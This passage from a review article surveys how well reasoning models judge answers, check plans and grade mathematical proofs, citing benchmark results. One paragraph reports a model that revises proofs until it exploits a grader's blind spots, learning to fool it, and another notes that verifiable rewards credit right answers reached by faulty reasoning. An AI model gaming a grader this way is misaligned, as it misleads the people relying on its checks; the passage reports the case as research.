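| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1 | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1 | 92.5 | 88.4 |

The reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 by 16 to 21 points on JudgeBench and by at most about 3 on the other two tests. Part of this difference comes from wrong labels in HaluEval, which limit every model's score. A member of Li's team checked 26 HaluEval answers on which GPT-6 and another judge had both disagreed with the official label, and the evidence did not support the label on 24 of them. Even so, GPT-5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-4.1 on one test and 1 point higher on another, which suggests that reasoning helps mainly where the judge has to work something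 out.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reported 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning on. He averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders, so a judge could get credit for a pair even if its verdict changed with the order. These two judges changed their verdicts on at most 2.6% of pairs, so under the original rule Opus 5.5 would score at least 92% and GPT-5.6 at least 90%, well above o1-preview's 75%.

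With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% and changed its verdict on 9.7% of pairs, which puts it between 75% and 84% under the original rule. GPT-4o had scored 51%, also giving only a verdict. So much of the improvement appears even without written reasoning. Reasoning training may have caused some of that improvement, but the models are about two years apart and differ in many other ways.

Turning reasoning on cut GPT-5.6's errors by a little over half. It cut errors by about the same proportion for Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, whose score rose from 65.6% to 84.0%, although Subramanian ran the reasoning version in only one order. These comparisons show what thinking adds for a given model, not what the training changed.

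Scores for open models need more care because *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two JudgeBench figures for each model. The first is the accuracy of the model's own verdicts, which was 93.5% for Kimi-K3, 90.9% for Qwen3.6-27B and 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The second is the accuracy after the researchers replaced each verdict with a weighted sum of the model's answers about 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and correctness. This change lowered Kimi-K3's accuracy to 80.5%, so the second figure is a poor measure of how well the model judges unaided.

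Even the first figures shouldn't be ranked with the older scores, because they come from 154 pairs, each shown in only one order, in a collection that the researchers had already screened using another Qwen model's verdicts. Li and colleagues measured Qwen3.6-27B at only 72.3% on the original 350 pairs, partly because they counted failed calls to the model as errors.

### How much of the gain is solving?

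No study here repeats the comparison of judging and solving scores for reasoning models, but one of Subramanian's experiments comes close. GPT-5.6, with reasoning on, solved each JudgeBench problem without seeing the two candidate answers and wrote a short reference answer. Each of 14 decision models, which return probabilities for given options and generate no text, then estimated how well each candidate's final answer agreed with the reference. Eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, and GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% when it judged the pairs itself.

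Solving the problem and matching the result therefore reproduces nearly all of GPT-5.6's performance as a judge. If the matching made no mistakes, a wrong reference would either match the wrong candidate or match neither and leave a guess, so the top score of 93.4% implies that GPT-5.6 solved roughly 87% to 93% of the problems. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 55% at solving and 57% at judging. The two abilities seem to have risen together, at least on these questions.

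On most kinds of question, a 4-billion-parameter decision model called Kev-4B, given a reference answer, came close to Opus 5.5, which had none. Code was again the exception, with Kev-4B scoring 79% on coding pairs and Opus 5.5 scoring 98%. A short description of a correct program doesn't show whether another program has a bug. Opus 5.5's score on these pairs is better evidence that it was checking the answers than its score on problems with a single number as the answer.

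Li and colleagues found a similar divide when they compared GPT-6 with Jev, a commercial decision model. Both got 99% to 100% on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bug is visible in the text. Jev scored 21 points lower than GPT-6 on JudgeBench's coding pairs, where the judge has to trace the program. It also did worse on logic puzzles, with 68% to GPT-6's 96%, but any difference on chat quality was within sampling error.

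The advantage of reasoning also disappears on the easiest and hardest items. Li and colleagues sorted items from JudgeBench, RewardBench and HaluEval by how many of 13 other models judged them wrongly. Jev and GPT-6 both scored nearly 100% on items that all 13 got right, and both scored 9.6% on items that at least 10 got wrong. Many of the labels in the hardest group are questionable, so the low scores don't establish that judges fail on problems they can't solve. Even so, the gains are concentrated on problems of medium difficulty, which reasoning models can mostly solve.

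### Order effects and harder tests

JudgeBench has little room left to rank the best models. A score of 93.1% means 24 errors in 350 pairs, with a sampling error of nearly 3 points either way. The labels are reasonably reliable. A person who couldn't see them examined the 69 pairs that only one of Jev and GPT-6 had judged correctly, and sided with GPT-6 on 57, sided with Jev on one, and reached no firm verdict on the other 11. The questions have also been public since 2024, so some may have been in newer models' training data.

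A judge that does well on JudgeBench may not do well elsewhere. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on JudgeBench, RewardBench and MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, and found that a judge's rank shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Two judges in commercial use gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, yet had a severe bias towards answers in one position. Repeating a question with the answers in the same order cannot reveal that bias, so the very low reversal rates of GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 are more reassuring than repeatability would be.

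Code judging looks less reliable on a wider test. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) compares 26 judges on writing code, repairing it and writing tests for it. Small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B could beat chat models of up to 70 billion parameters, which supports the pattern in the JudgeBench scores. But changing the order of the answers, renaming variables or adding misleading comments made every model's verdicts unstable, even though none of these changes affects whether a program works.

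Judges are also less accurate when the work they assess is a chain of actions. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on 3,808 workflows in which a model calls software tools and later calls depend on earlier ones. On the hard tasks, with no correct solution to compare against, all the judges levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy, regardless of size.

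## Did they get better at checking plans as well as making them?

Classical planning is useful for studying how models judge chains of actions, because a short program can determine with certainty whether a plan works. Reasoning models have become far better at making such plans, and the best now rival specialised planning software. They also seem to be better at finding the faulty step in a plan, though far fewer studies have measured this. There is much less evidence that they can recognise when no plan exists.

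### What a plan checker does

Blocksworld is a toy problem about stacking blocks. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the hand that moves the blocks is empty. The goal is to have A on B. This plan works:

| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, nothing is on A |
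| Put down C | The hand holds C | C is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| Stack A on B | The hand holds A, nothing is on B | A is on B, the hand is empty |

The middle column lists each action's preconditions and the last column lists its effects. A checker takes the actions in order, tests whether each one's preconditions hold, and updates the state. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds. If the plan left out "put down C", the checker would reject it at "pick up A" because the hand would still hold C. If the plan stopped after three actions, every action would be legal but A would not be on B.

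*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) defines planning formally. A state s is the set of facts currently true. An action a is possible if its preconditions are all in s, and it changes the state to (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of facts it makes false and add(a) the set it makes true. A plan is valid if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the final state contains every fact in the goal. Checking a plan takes one pass through it, while finding one can mean searching an enormous number of states, so if judging is easier than generating on any task, it should be easier on planning.

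### GPT-4 as a checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 did not benefit much from this advantage. They gave it 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two linked points may share a colour. The other two were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with misleading names, so that an action called "succumb" might require a fact called "pain". GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate prompt. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with its own criticism in view, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program did the judging. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

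| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and reports the first error | Program checks 15 attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4's self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. Elsewhere, its main fault was rejecting correct answers and then going on to worse attempts. It rejected 21% of correct answers in Game of 24, 96% in graph colouring and 97% in Mystery Blocksworld. False acceptances were rarer, at 10%, 6.5% and 0.5% of wrong answers respectively. In graph colouring it accepted a slightly larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Its accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld was 80%, but a checker that rejected everything would have scored 79%.

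In ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 19% of the wrong plans and rejected 15% of the right ones. The error counts imply an accuracy of 82%, but the paper gives 72%. Stechly and colleagues attribute most of the gain from using a program to check plans to its reliable verdicts rather than its feedback, since repeating the prompt without feedback did about as well on two of the tasks. Blocksworld fits that explanation less well, because telling the model its first error beat repeating the prompt by 19 points.

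GPT-4 may have checked plans badly partly because it didn't work through them step by step. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chat model from 2024, to look up each action's preconditions, test them, and write out the resulting state. With worked examples and a majority vote over five checks, its success on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. When a program did the checking instead, success reached 91.5%.

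On problems with up to seven blocks, a single check of this kind raised success from 56% to 80%, and most of that gain came from the instructions in the prompt. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the definitions of the actions, success after the check was 74%. Removing the three-step procedure as well lowered it to 64%, and without the instruction to verify each action it was 57.5%. Reasoning models tend to do this bookkeeping unprompted, so they should check plans better than chat models. But the experiment also suggests that a better prompt could have produced some of the apparent gain from reasoning training.

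### What o1 could and couldn't do

About a week after o1-preview's release, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on PlanBench, a benchmark the same group had built in 2022. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, o1-preview solved 97.8%, and the best chat model solved 62.6%. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 52.8%, where no chat model had reached 5%. With random strings in place of the names, it solved 37.3%. It did worse on longer problems even with ordinary names, solving 24% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps.

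Running a hundred problems cost $42 with o1-preview, compared with $0.65 with GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in the 600-problem sets, taking about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more.

The same study also tested judgment directly, using 100 Blocksworld problems made unsolvable by adding a requirement to the goal. In the example above, adding "B on A" to the goal "A on B" would make the goal impossible. Blocks can be moved into any consistent arrangement, so an impossible goal must contradict itself, and a model can find the contradiction without any search. Yet o1-preview identified only 27% of these problems as impossible. It returned an empty plan for 19% and a full, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54%.

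On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview could solve nearly all the solvable problems and never called one impossible, but it identified only 27% of the impossible ones. If "solvable" counts as acceptance, its true positive rate was 100% and its true negative rate was 27%, which gives a balanced F1 of about 43 out of 100. With random names, it called 16% of the impossible problems impossible, but also 11.5% of the solvable ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible, so o1-preview was an improvement, but only on the version with familiar names.

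A follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), put o1-preview in a loop with a program that checked its answers and returned feedback. On the 110 longer Blocksworld problems, its success rose from 24% to 98% within seven rounds. It rose from 64% to 94% on hard graph colouring, and from 13% to 44% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. So o1-preview could find valid plans for almost all the long Blocksworld problems, but its first answer was usually wrong. A reliable check of its own would have caught those failures. It may not have had enough time to run one, since the early version seemed to have a limit on how long it could think.

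### Tests that hand the model a plan

A few studies have tested whether reasoning models can check a finished plan. *ACPBench* (2024) covers seven planning skills, including plan validation. Across these skills, o1 did better than the best chat models on the multiple-choice questions but not on the yes-or-no questions.

Kokel and colleagues then replaced these formats with open questions drawn from 13 kinds of planning problem. For the validation task, they took a working plan, replaced one action with an impossible one, and asked for the position of the first action that can't be carried out. The smaller o1-mini found it 78% of the time, and o1-preview at most 66%. But o1-preview was better at making plans on PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld, where it solved 98% of problems and o1-mini solved 57%. This is a good reason not to infer checking ability from planning scores.

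The same benchmark has a task closer to planning, in which the model names an action that makes progress toward the goal. On this task, o1-preview scored 80%, well above its validation score, though this task can have several right answers and validation has only one.

Newer open models do much better at validation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, ran the test on models from three families. These are the scores, in percent, of two of them with thinking turned on:

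| Task | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first impossible action in a plan | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| List everything an action changes | 76.2 | 77.7 |
| Name a fact that can never become true, or answer that there is none | 56.9 | 46.9 |
| Name a fact that every successful plan must pass through | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| List every action that is possible now | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Name an action that can never become possible, or answer that there is none | 6.9 | 7.7 |

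Both models can usually tell that a given action is impossible, but they rarely list all the possible actions without a mistake. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a list that omits one action scores zero. Every plan in the validation task contains an error, so the score doesn't show whether a model would reject good plans. Rejecting good plans was GPT-4's main fault on three of its four tasks.

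Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that, across the model families, larger size and more thinking were associated with better results on validation and on predicting effects, but made little difference to judgments about what can never happen. Those judgments are closely related to recognising an unsolvable problem, so o1's weakness there seems to persist in newer open models. The study didn't test the leading proprietary models, which may do better.

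None of these studies tests the same reasoning model on both writing whole plans and judging good and bad ones for the same problems. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether checking improved as much as planning.

### Has checking become part of planning?

Models have become much better at making plans since o1. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, the best of three conventional planners solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-4.1 solved only 20. Gemini still solved 231 when all the names were replaced with random strings.

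Some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps. To write one, a model has to keep track of what each action changes, which is most of what a checker does, so reasoning models may now do much of their checking while they plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% unaided on four PlanBench tests, and that a pipeline built around PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, changed that average by only 0.1 points. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) describes directly training a model to check a plan as it writes it, by testing preconditions and applying effects. Up to 94% of the resulting plans were valid.

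A model can produce a long valid plan without careful checking, though. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved Blocksworld by moving every block to the table and then building the towers from scratch, a method in which most preconditions hold automatically. A model can also check each option and still search badly. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), which tests models in a grid world, attributes a planning failure to models checking candidate routes without keeping track of the ones they have ruled out.

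Valmeekam and his co-authors argue that high accuracy cannot replace a guarantee of correctness when mistakes are dangerous or irreversible. A sound checker never approves a plan that breaks the formal rules, however the model produced it. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with VAL, a standard plan-checking program. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 problems unsolved. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the PDDL pipeline, which solved every problem in three of the four PlanBench tests. *SafeInferCom* (2026) runs VAL earlier, on intermediate plans while the model is still reasoning.

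The two positions are compatible, because a model that checks its own work well leaves fewer bad plans for a program to reject. The guarantee depends on a correct formal description of the problem, which many everyday plans, such as holiday itineraries, don't come with, and models can't always be trusted to write one. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to work out which facts could become true, its score on naming an unreachable fact fell from 57% to 35%, mostly because the program misrepresented the problem or explored it wrongly. When the researchers supplied the complete list of reachable facts, the score rose to 70%.

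A program like VAL also cannot identify an unsolvable problem, because it only checks the plans it receives and would keep rejecting them indefinitely. Proving that no plan exists takes an exhaustive search, which even a conventional planner may not finish. When preparing their lists, Huang, Zhang and colleagues had to leave one action's status unresolved after 600 seconds of searching.

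## Can reasoning models grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language?

Reasoning models have become good at grading competition proofs. By late 2025, the best models agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other. On research mathematics, the models still miss many errors that specialists find. Proofs are a harder test than plans because no program can decide whether an argument in ordinary language is valid. People have to supply the correct marks, and they also overlook errors.

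### Why a grader can't just match the answer

Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a reference. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that point C is the midpoint of XY, so good and bad attempts end with the same conclusion. When a problem does have a short answer, a model can reach it by faulty reasoning. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind correct final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model the same reward for a right answer whether or not its reasoning is valid.

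Pandit and colleagues instruct markers for Hard2Verify, their proof-checking benchmark, to count a step as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, jumps to a conclusion, applies a theorem whose conditions don't hold, or leaves out a case. For example, a proof about all real numbers might be presented as settling the positive ones but cover only positive whole numbers. A missing case is awkward to mark because the proof never mentions it, so markers assign the error to the step that draws the conclusion. They must also check whether "the other case is similar" is true.

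*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes another difficulty. A single false claim can make a whole argument fail even when every later step is valid in itself, and there may be no obvious sign of the error.

### The first attempts went badly

Early reasoning models were poor graders even with a lot of help. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad, testing the first of them within hours of the problems' release and adding newer models later. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experts marked each solution out of 7, so a perfect paper would score 42. The researchers then asked three models to mark the same solutions, and gave them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good marking. These are some of the average totals:

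| Solutions written by | Human marks | o3-mini's marks | Claude 3.7's marks | o4-mini's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average over all eleven models | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

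The model graders often gave points for unjustified reasoning. o3-mini gave its highest marks to QwQ-32B, whose solutions the experts judged nearly worthless, so its marks were unreliable even for ranking the solutions.

The newest of the three graders, o4-mini, came closest to the human marks, but it overrated the four OpenAI models by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8. Petrov and colleagues treat this as bias towards models from the same company. They also observed that o3-mini and o1-pro wrote unusually clear solutions, so clarity may explain the difference instead.

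### Close to human agreement on right or wrong

Much of the same team got far better results a few months later with a simpler task. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection rounds, marked each proof as correct or incorrect. The researchers tested models on 292 of these proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 85.4%, o3 on 83.1% and DeepSeek-R1 on 80.9%. The chat model GPT-4.1 agreed on 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

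When two people marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-5 agreed with people. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If graders err independently, 90.4% agreement implies that a person is right about 95% of the time, and the same reasoning puts GPT-5 at about 94%. Both estimates are generous, because graders may well miss the same subtle errors.

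Dekoninck and colleagues credit the improvement over *Proof or Bluff?* to newer models, more problems, clearer prompts and a yes-or-no verdict instead of a mark out of 7. The change to a yes-or-no verdict probably matters a lot, because a grader can notice that a proof fails and still misjudge how much partial credit it deserves.

Giving the graders a correct solution made little difference to their accuracy. GPT-5's went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 2.7 points, and o3's rose by 2.8. On JudgeBench, by contrast, a reference answer brought small models close to the best judges, because they could match each candidate against it. A valid proof may take a completely different route from the reference, so the grader still has to follow the argument. The strongest graders may also have known how to solve most of these problems already, in which case the reference added nothing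 new.

Graders did better when they could compare proofs. In another experiment, o4-mini chose among eight of its own proofs for each problem. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time, and one that o4-mini had marked as correct was right 36% of the time. A tournament in which o4-mini compared the proofs two at a time raised this to 47%. The model could often tell which of two proofs was sounder even when its verdicts on individual proofs were unreliable.

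### Hard2Verify and the habit of accepting everything

A grader can reach the right verdict on a whole proof for the wrong reason, so Pandit and colleagues had people mark every step to see which errors a grader catches. They took 80 problems from ten competitions held or published since 2024, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. Removing badly formatted solutions left 200, with 1,860 steps in total. The 52 annotators, most of whom had graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent an average of 90 minutes marking each solution, which then went through three rounds of review.

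The marking is strict. Any step that depends on an earlier error counts as wrong, even if its own logic is sound. The experts marked 58% of the steps as correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. The table shows how some of the 29 verifiers did. The last two columns count a solution as accepted if the verifier approved all its steps:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (TPR, %) | Wrong steps caught (TNR, %) | Balanced F1 | Solutions accepted | Of those, fully correct |
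|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 46 | 36 (78%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 49 | 34 (69%) |
| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 76 | 38 (50%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3 | 47.6 | 62.3 | 91 | 35 (38%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 106 | 41 (39%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 167 | 41 (25%) |

Strong and weak verifiers differ almost entirely in how often they catch wrong steps. GPT-4.1 accepts nearly every step, so it accepts slightly more of the correct ones than GPT-5 does, but its approval is almost no evidence that a solution is correct. A solution picked at random has a 21% chance of being fully correct. The chance is 25% if GPT-4.1 accepts the solution and 78% if GPT-5 does.

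The step scores overstate how many separate mistakes each verifier found or missed. The flawed solutions contain about five wrong steps each, many wrong only because they build on an earlier error, so a verifier that overlooks one mistake can miss several wrong steps. GPT-5 was also better at rejecting flawed solutions than at finding where they failed. It rejected 148 of the 158, but marked the same first wrong step as the experts in only 107.

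In one of the paper's case studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working on a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist. It showed that two expressions were equal at one value and then treated them as the same polynomial. This was an error because different polynomials can be equal at one value, as x² and 2x − 1 are when x = 1. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker verifier, approved the step without mentioning the error. It caught only 37% of wrong steps overall, and Pandit and colleagues found that it repeatedly accepted claims with partial or missing justification.

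Process reward models (PRMs) did much worse here than on shorter problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on the same task here.

### Is checking a proof easier than writing one?

Pandit and colleagues conclude that judging proof steps tends to be easier than writing them, because the three generators judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a verifier can match the share written correctly just by approving every step. On the full set of 1,860 steps, such a verifier would agree with the experts on 58%. GPT-4.1 agreed on 63%. It correctly rejected about 110 steps and wrongly rejected about 19, so it beats that baseline while missing 670 of the 780 wrong steps. GPT-5 agreed on 88%, correctly rejecting about 614 steps and wrongly rejecting about 61. That is a real achievement, but the comparison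 can't show whether it is a greater one than writing correct proofs.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check. However, they also observe that the 23 critic models among the verifiers rank roughly by their ability to solve very hard problems, and they suspect that a verifier needs some minimum solving ability to check well.

There is a closer comparison in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), in which Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on writing proofs and on grading them. The writing test has 30 advanced problems, and human experts mark the proofs. The grading test, IMO-GradingBench, has 1,000 proofs that other models wrote for the same 30 problems. The grader sees only the problem and the proof, and has to sort the proof into one of four classes: correct, almost correct, partly correct or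 incorrect. The classes are about equally common, so guessing scores 25%. Five reasoning models took both tests:

| Model | Points earned for its own proofs (%) | Proofs graded into the right class (%) | Average grading error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 65.7 | 50.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6 | 52.5 | 20.5 |
| o3 | 20.5 | 54.0 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6 | 44.3 | 30.2 |
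| o4-mini (high effort) | 11.4 | 47.3 | 25.2 |

Among these models, large gains in proof writing came with little or no gain in grading. The version of Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO earned more than three times as many points as o3 for its own proofs, but it was no better at choosing the right class when grading. Its average error was slightly lower than o3's, but still far above the 3.9% that a perfect grader would get under this scoring.

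The grading scores probably understate the models' ability, because the line between "correct" and "almost correct" is partly subjective and some of the human marks are wrong. All five models are reasoning models, so the table doesn't show how much reasoning training improved grading.

Automatic grading can look much better than this when researchers average the marks. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines, and had it grade proofs from 14 models. Its average mark for each model correlated at 0.93 with the experts' average on the advanced problems. Averaging over 30 problems cancels many mistakes, so an automatic grader can rank models well without being reliable on any one proof. This grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked unusual but correct proofs too harshly.

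A model that revises its work until a grader approves can also end up exploiting the grader's weaknesses. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a case in which the grader repeatedly misses the same basic mistake across a family of proofs. Its remedy is to extract the key claims and check them without the surrounding argument. Human experts also graded full runs, and the paper treats a gap between their grades and the automatic ones as a possible sign that the model has learned to fool the grader.

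### Searching harder for errors

If weak verifiers fail by missing errors, checking a proof several times should help, but how much depends on how the verdicts are combined. Suppose one check has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle error. A majority vote over five independent checks would reject the proof only 16% of the time, which is worse than a single check. Rejecting the proof if any of the five checks finds an error would catch it 83% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵). But this rule would also reject more valid proofs. If a single check wrongly rejects 3% of them, five checks would wrongly reject 14%.

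*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that rejects a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. On IMO-GradingBench, majority voting made almost no difference, while the pessimistic rule's results kept improving as more checks were added. In its simplest form, the rule takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek ran DeepSeekMath-V2, a model it trained partly to check proofs, with 64 checks on each candidate proof.

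In their less compute-intensive version, the model first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, it checks each half separately, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds one. These three stages take at most seven checks. On the full IMO-GradingBench, with only 7-point proofs counted as correct, this method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%, and balanced F1 rose from 77 to 83.

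Some of that apparent loss turned out to be errors in the human marks. The researchers examined proofs that had received full marks from people but that a model had rejected:

| Model | Rejections examined | Real, serious error | Minor flaw | Groundless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

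Most objections from the three stronger models were justified to some degree, while nearly all of Qwen's were groundless. Benchmarks with human labels therefore now underrate the best graders. However, the review covered only rejections, so it couldn't reveal errors that both the model and the human markers had missed. The researchers were also assessing their own method.

A test on problem solving avoids some of this dependence on old labels. Huang, Tang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write, check and revise proofs for the 2025 IMO, then marked the final versions by hand. The model scored 13 of 42 points with no checking, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the staged method, which also used fewer tokens than the twelve checks. These scores come from single runs on six problems. Better checking can't fix a proof if the model starts without a workable idea, and the model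 scored zero on two of the problems under every method.

The wording of the prompt matters as much as the number of checks, and it can matter more than the choice of model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three sets of competition proofs. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of 11 points. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step marking lowered the score by 27 points because the model rejected many correct proofs.

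The smaller models were less consistent from one run to the next and accepted more flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues identified two common ways that graders accept a flawed proof. The grader may repeat the faulty reasoning and judge it correct, or it may fill a gap with its own argument and then pass the proof as if that argument had been there. Models that are better at solving problems could make the second mistake more often, because they can fill more gaps.

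One of their prompts uses this habit by telling the grader to repair the proof and then reject it if it needed any repairs. The researchers combined specialised prompts like this with general ones, and accepted a proof only if it passed at least 8 of 12 checks. On one of the three sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the frontier models. The researchers conclude that small models already have most of the mathematical ability they need. That seems fair for competition proofs, though the small model needed 12 checks per proof to match what a larger model did with one.

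### Proofs at research level

Research proofs are longer than competition proofs and depend on specialist results that a grader may not know. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, with 109 known errors in all. Even with the objections from eight readings of each paper pooled, GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the errors. It had found around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify with the same number of readings. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may be real errors that the authors never mentioned.

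The researchers also propose a way to make long proofs easier to check. A model rewrites the proof as small blocks, each stating its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary language. It then checks each block separately, taking as given the results that block relies on. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} contains both signs but doesn't contain the negative of either number. The model caught the error when the two claims appeared side by side in one block.

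For a stricter test, Barkallah and colleagues used First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own unpublished research and referee the proofs that AI systems submit. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, of which 13 contained a total of 24 errors. To get credit for finding an error, the grader had to quote the faulty passage and correctly explain what was wrong. GPT-5.5 at high effort, with web search, found 54% of the errors in one reading of the original proofs and 66% with the block method. With each method, about three quarters of its objections were right.

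The gap between the methods comes to about three errors, so it is weak evidence that blocks help on research proofs. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and checked which objections matched it, which could have affected its own score. GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-6 models that did well on JudgeBench, so today's best models may find more errors.

Rejecting a flawed research proof is easier than listing everything wrong with it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs with expert verdicts, and a single check of the whole proof caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed looked rigorous but relied on false mathematical facts outside the model's knowledge. A grader can follow the logic of such a proof correctly and still pass it if it doesn't know that a cited fact is false. A stricter procedure that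 checks every step failed to confirm 3 of the 11 valid proofs.

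## Why is it harder to check a long reasoning trace than a final answer?

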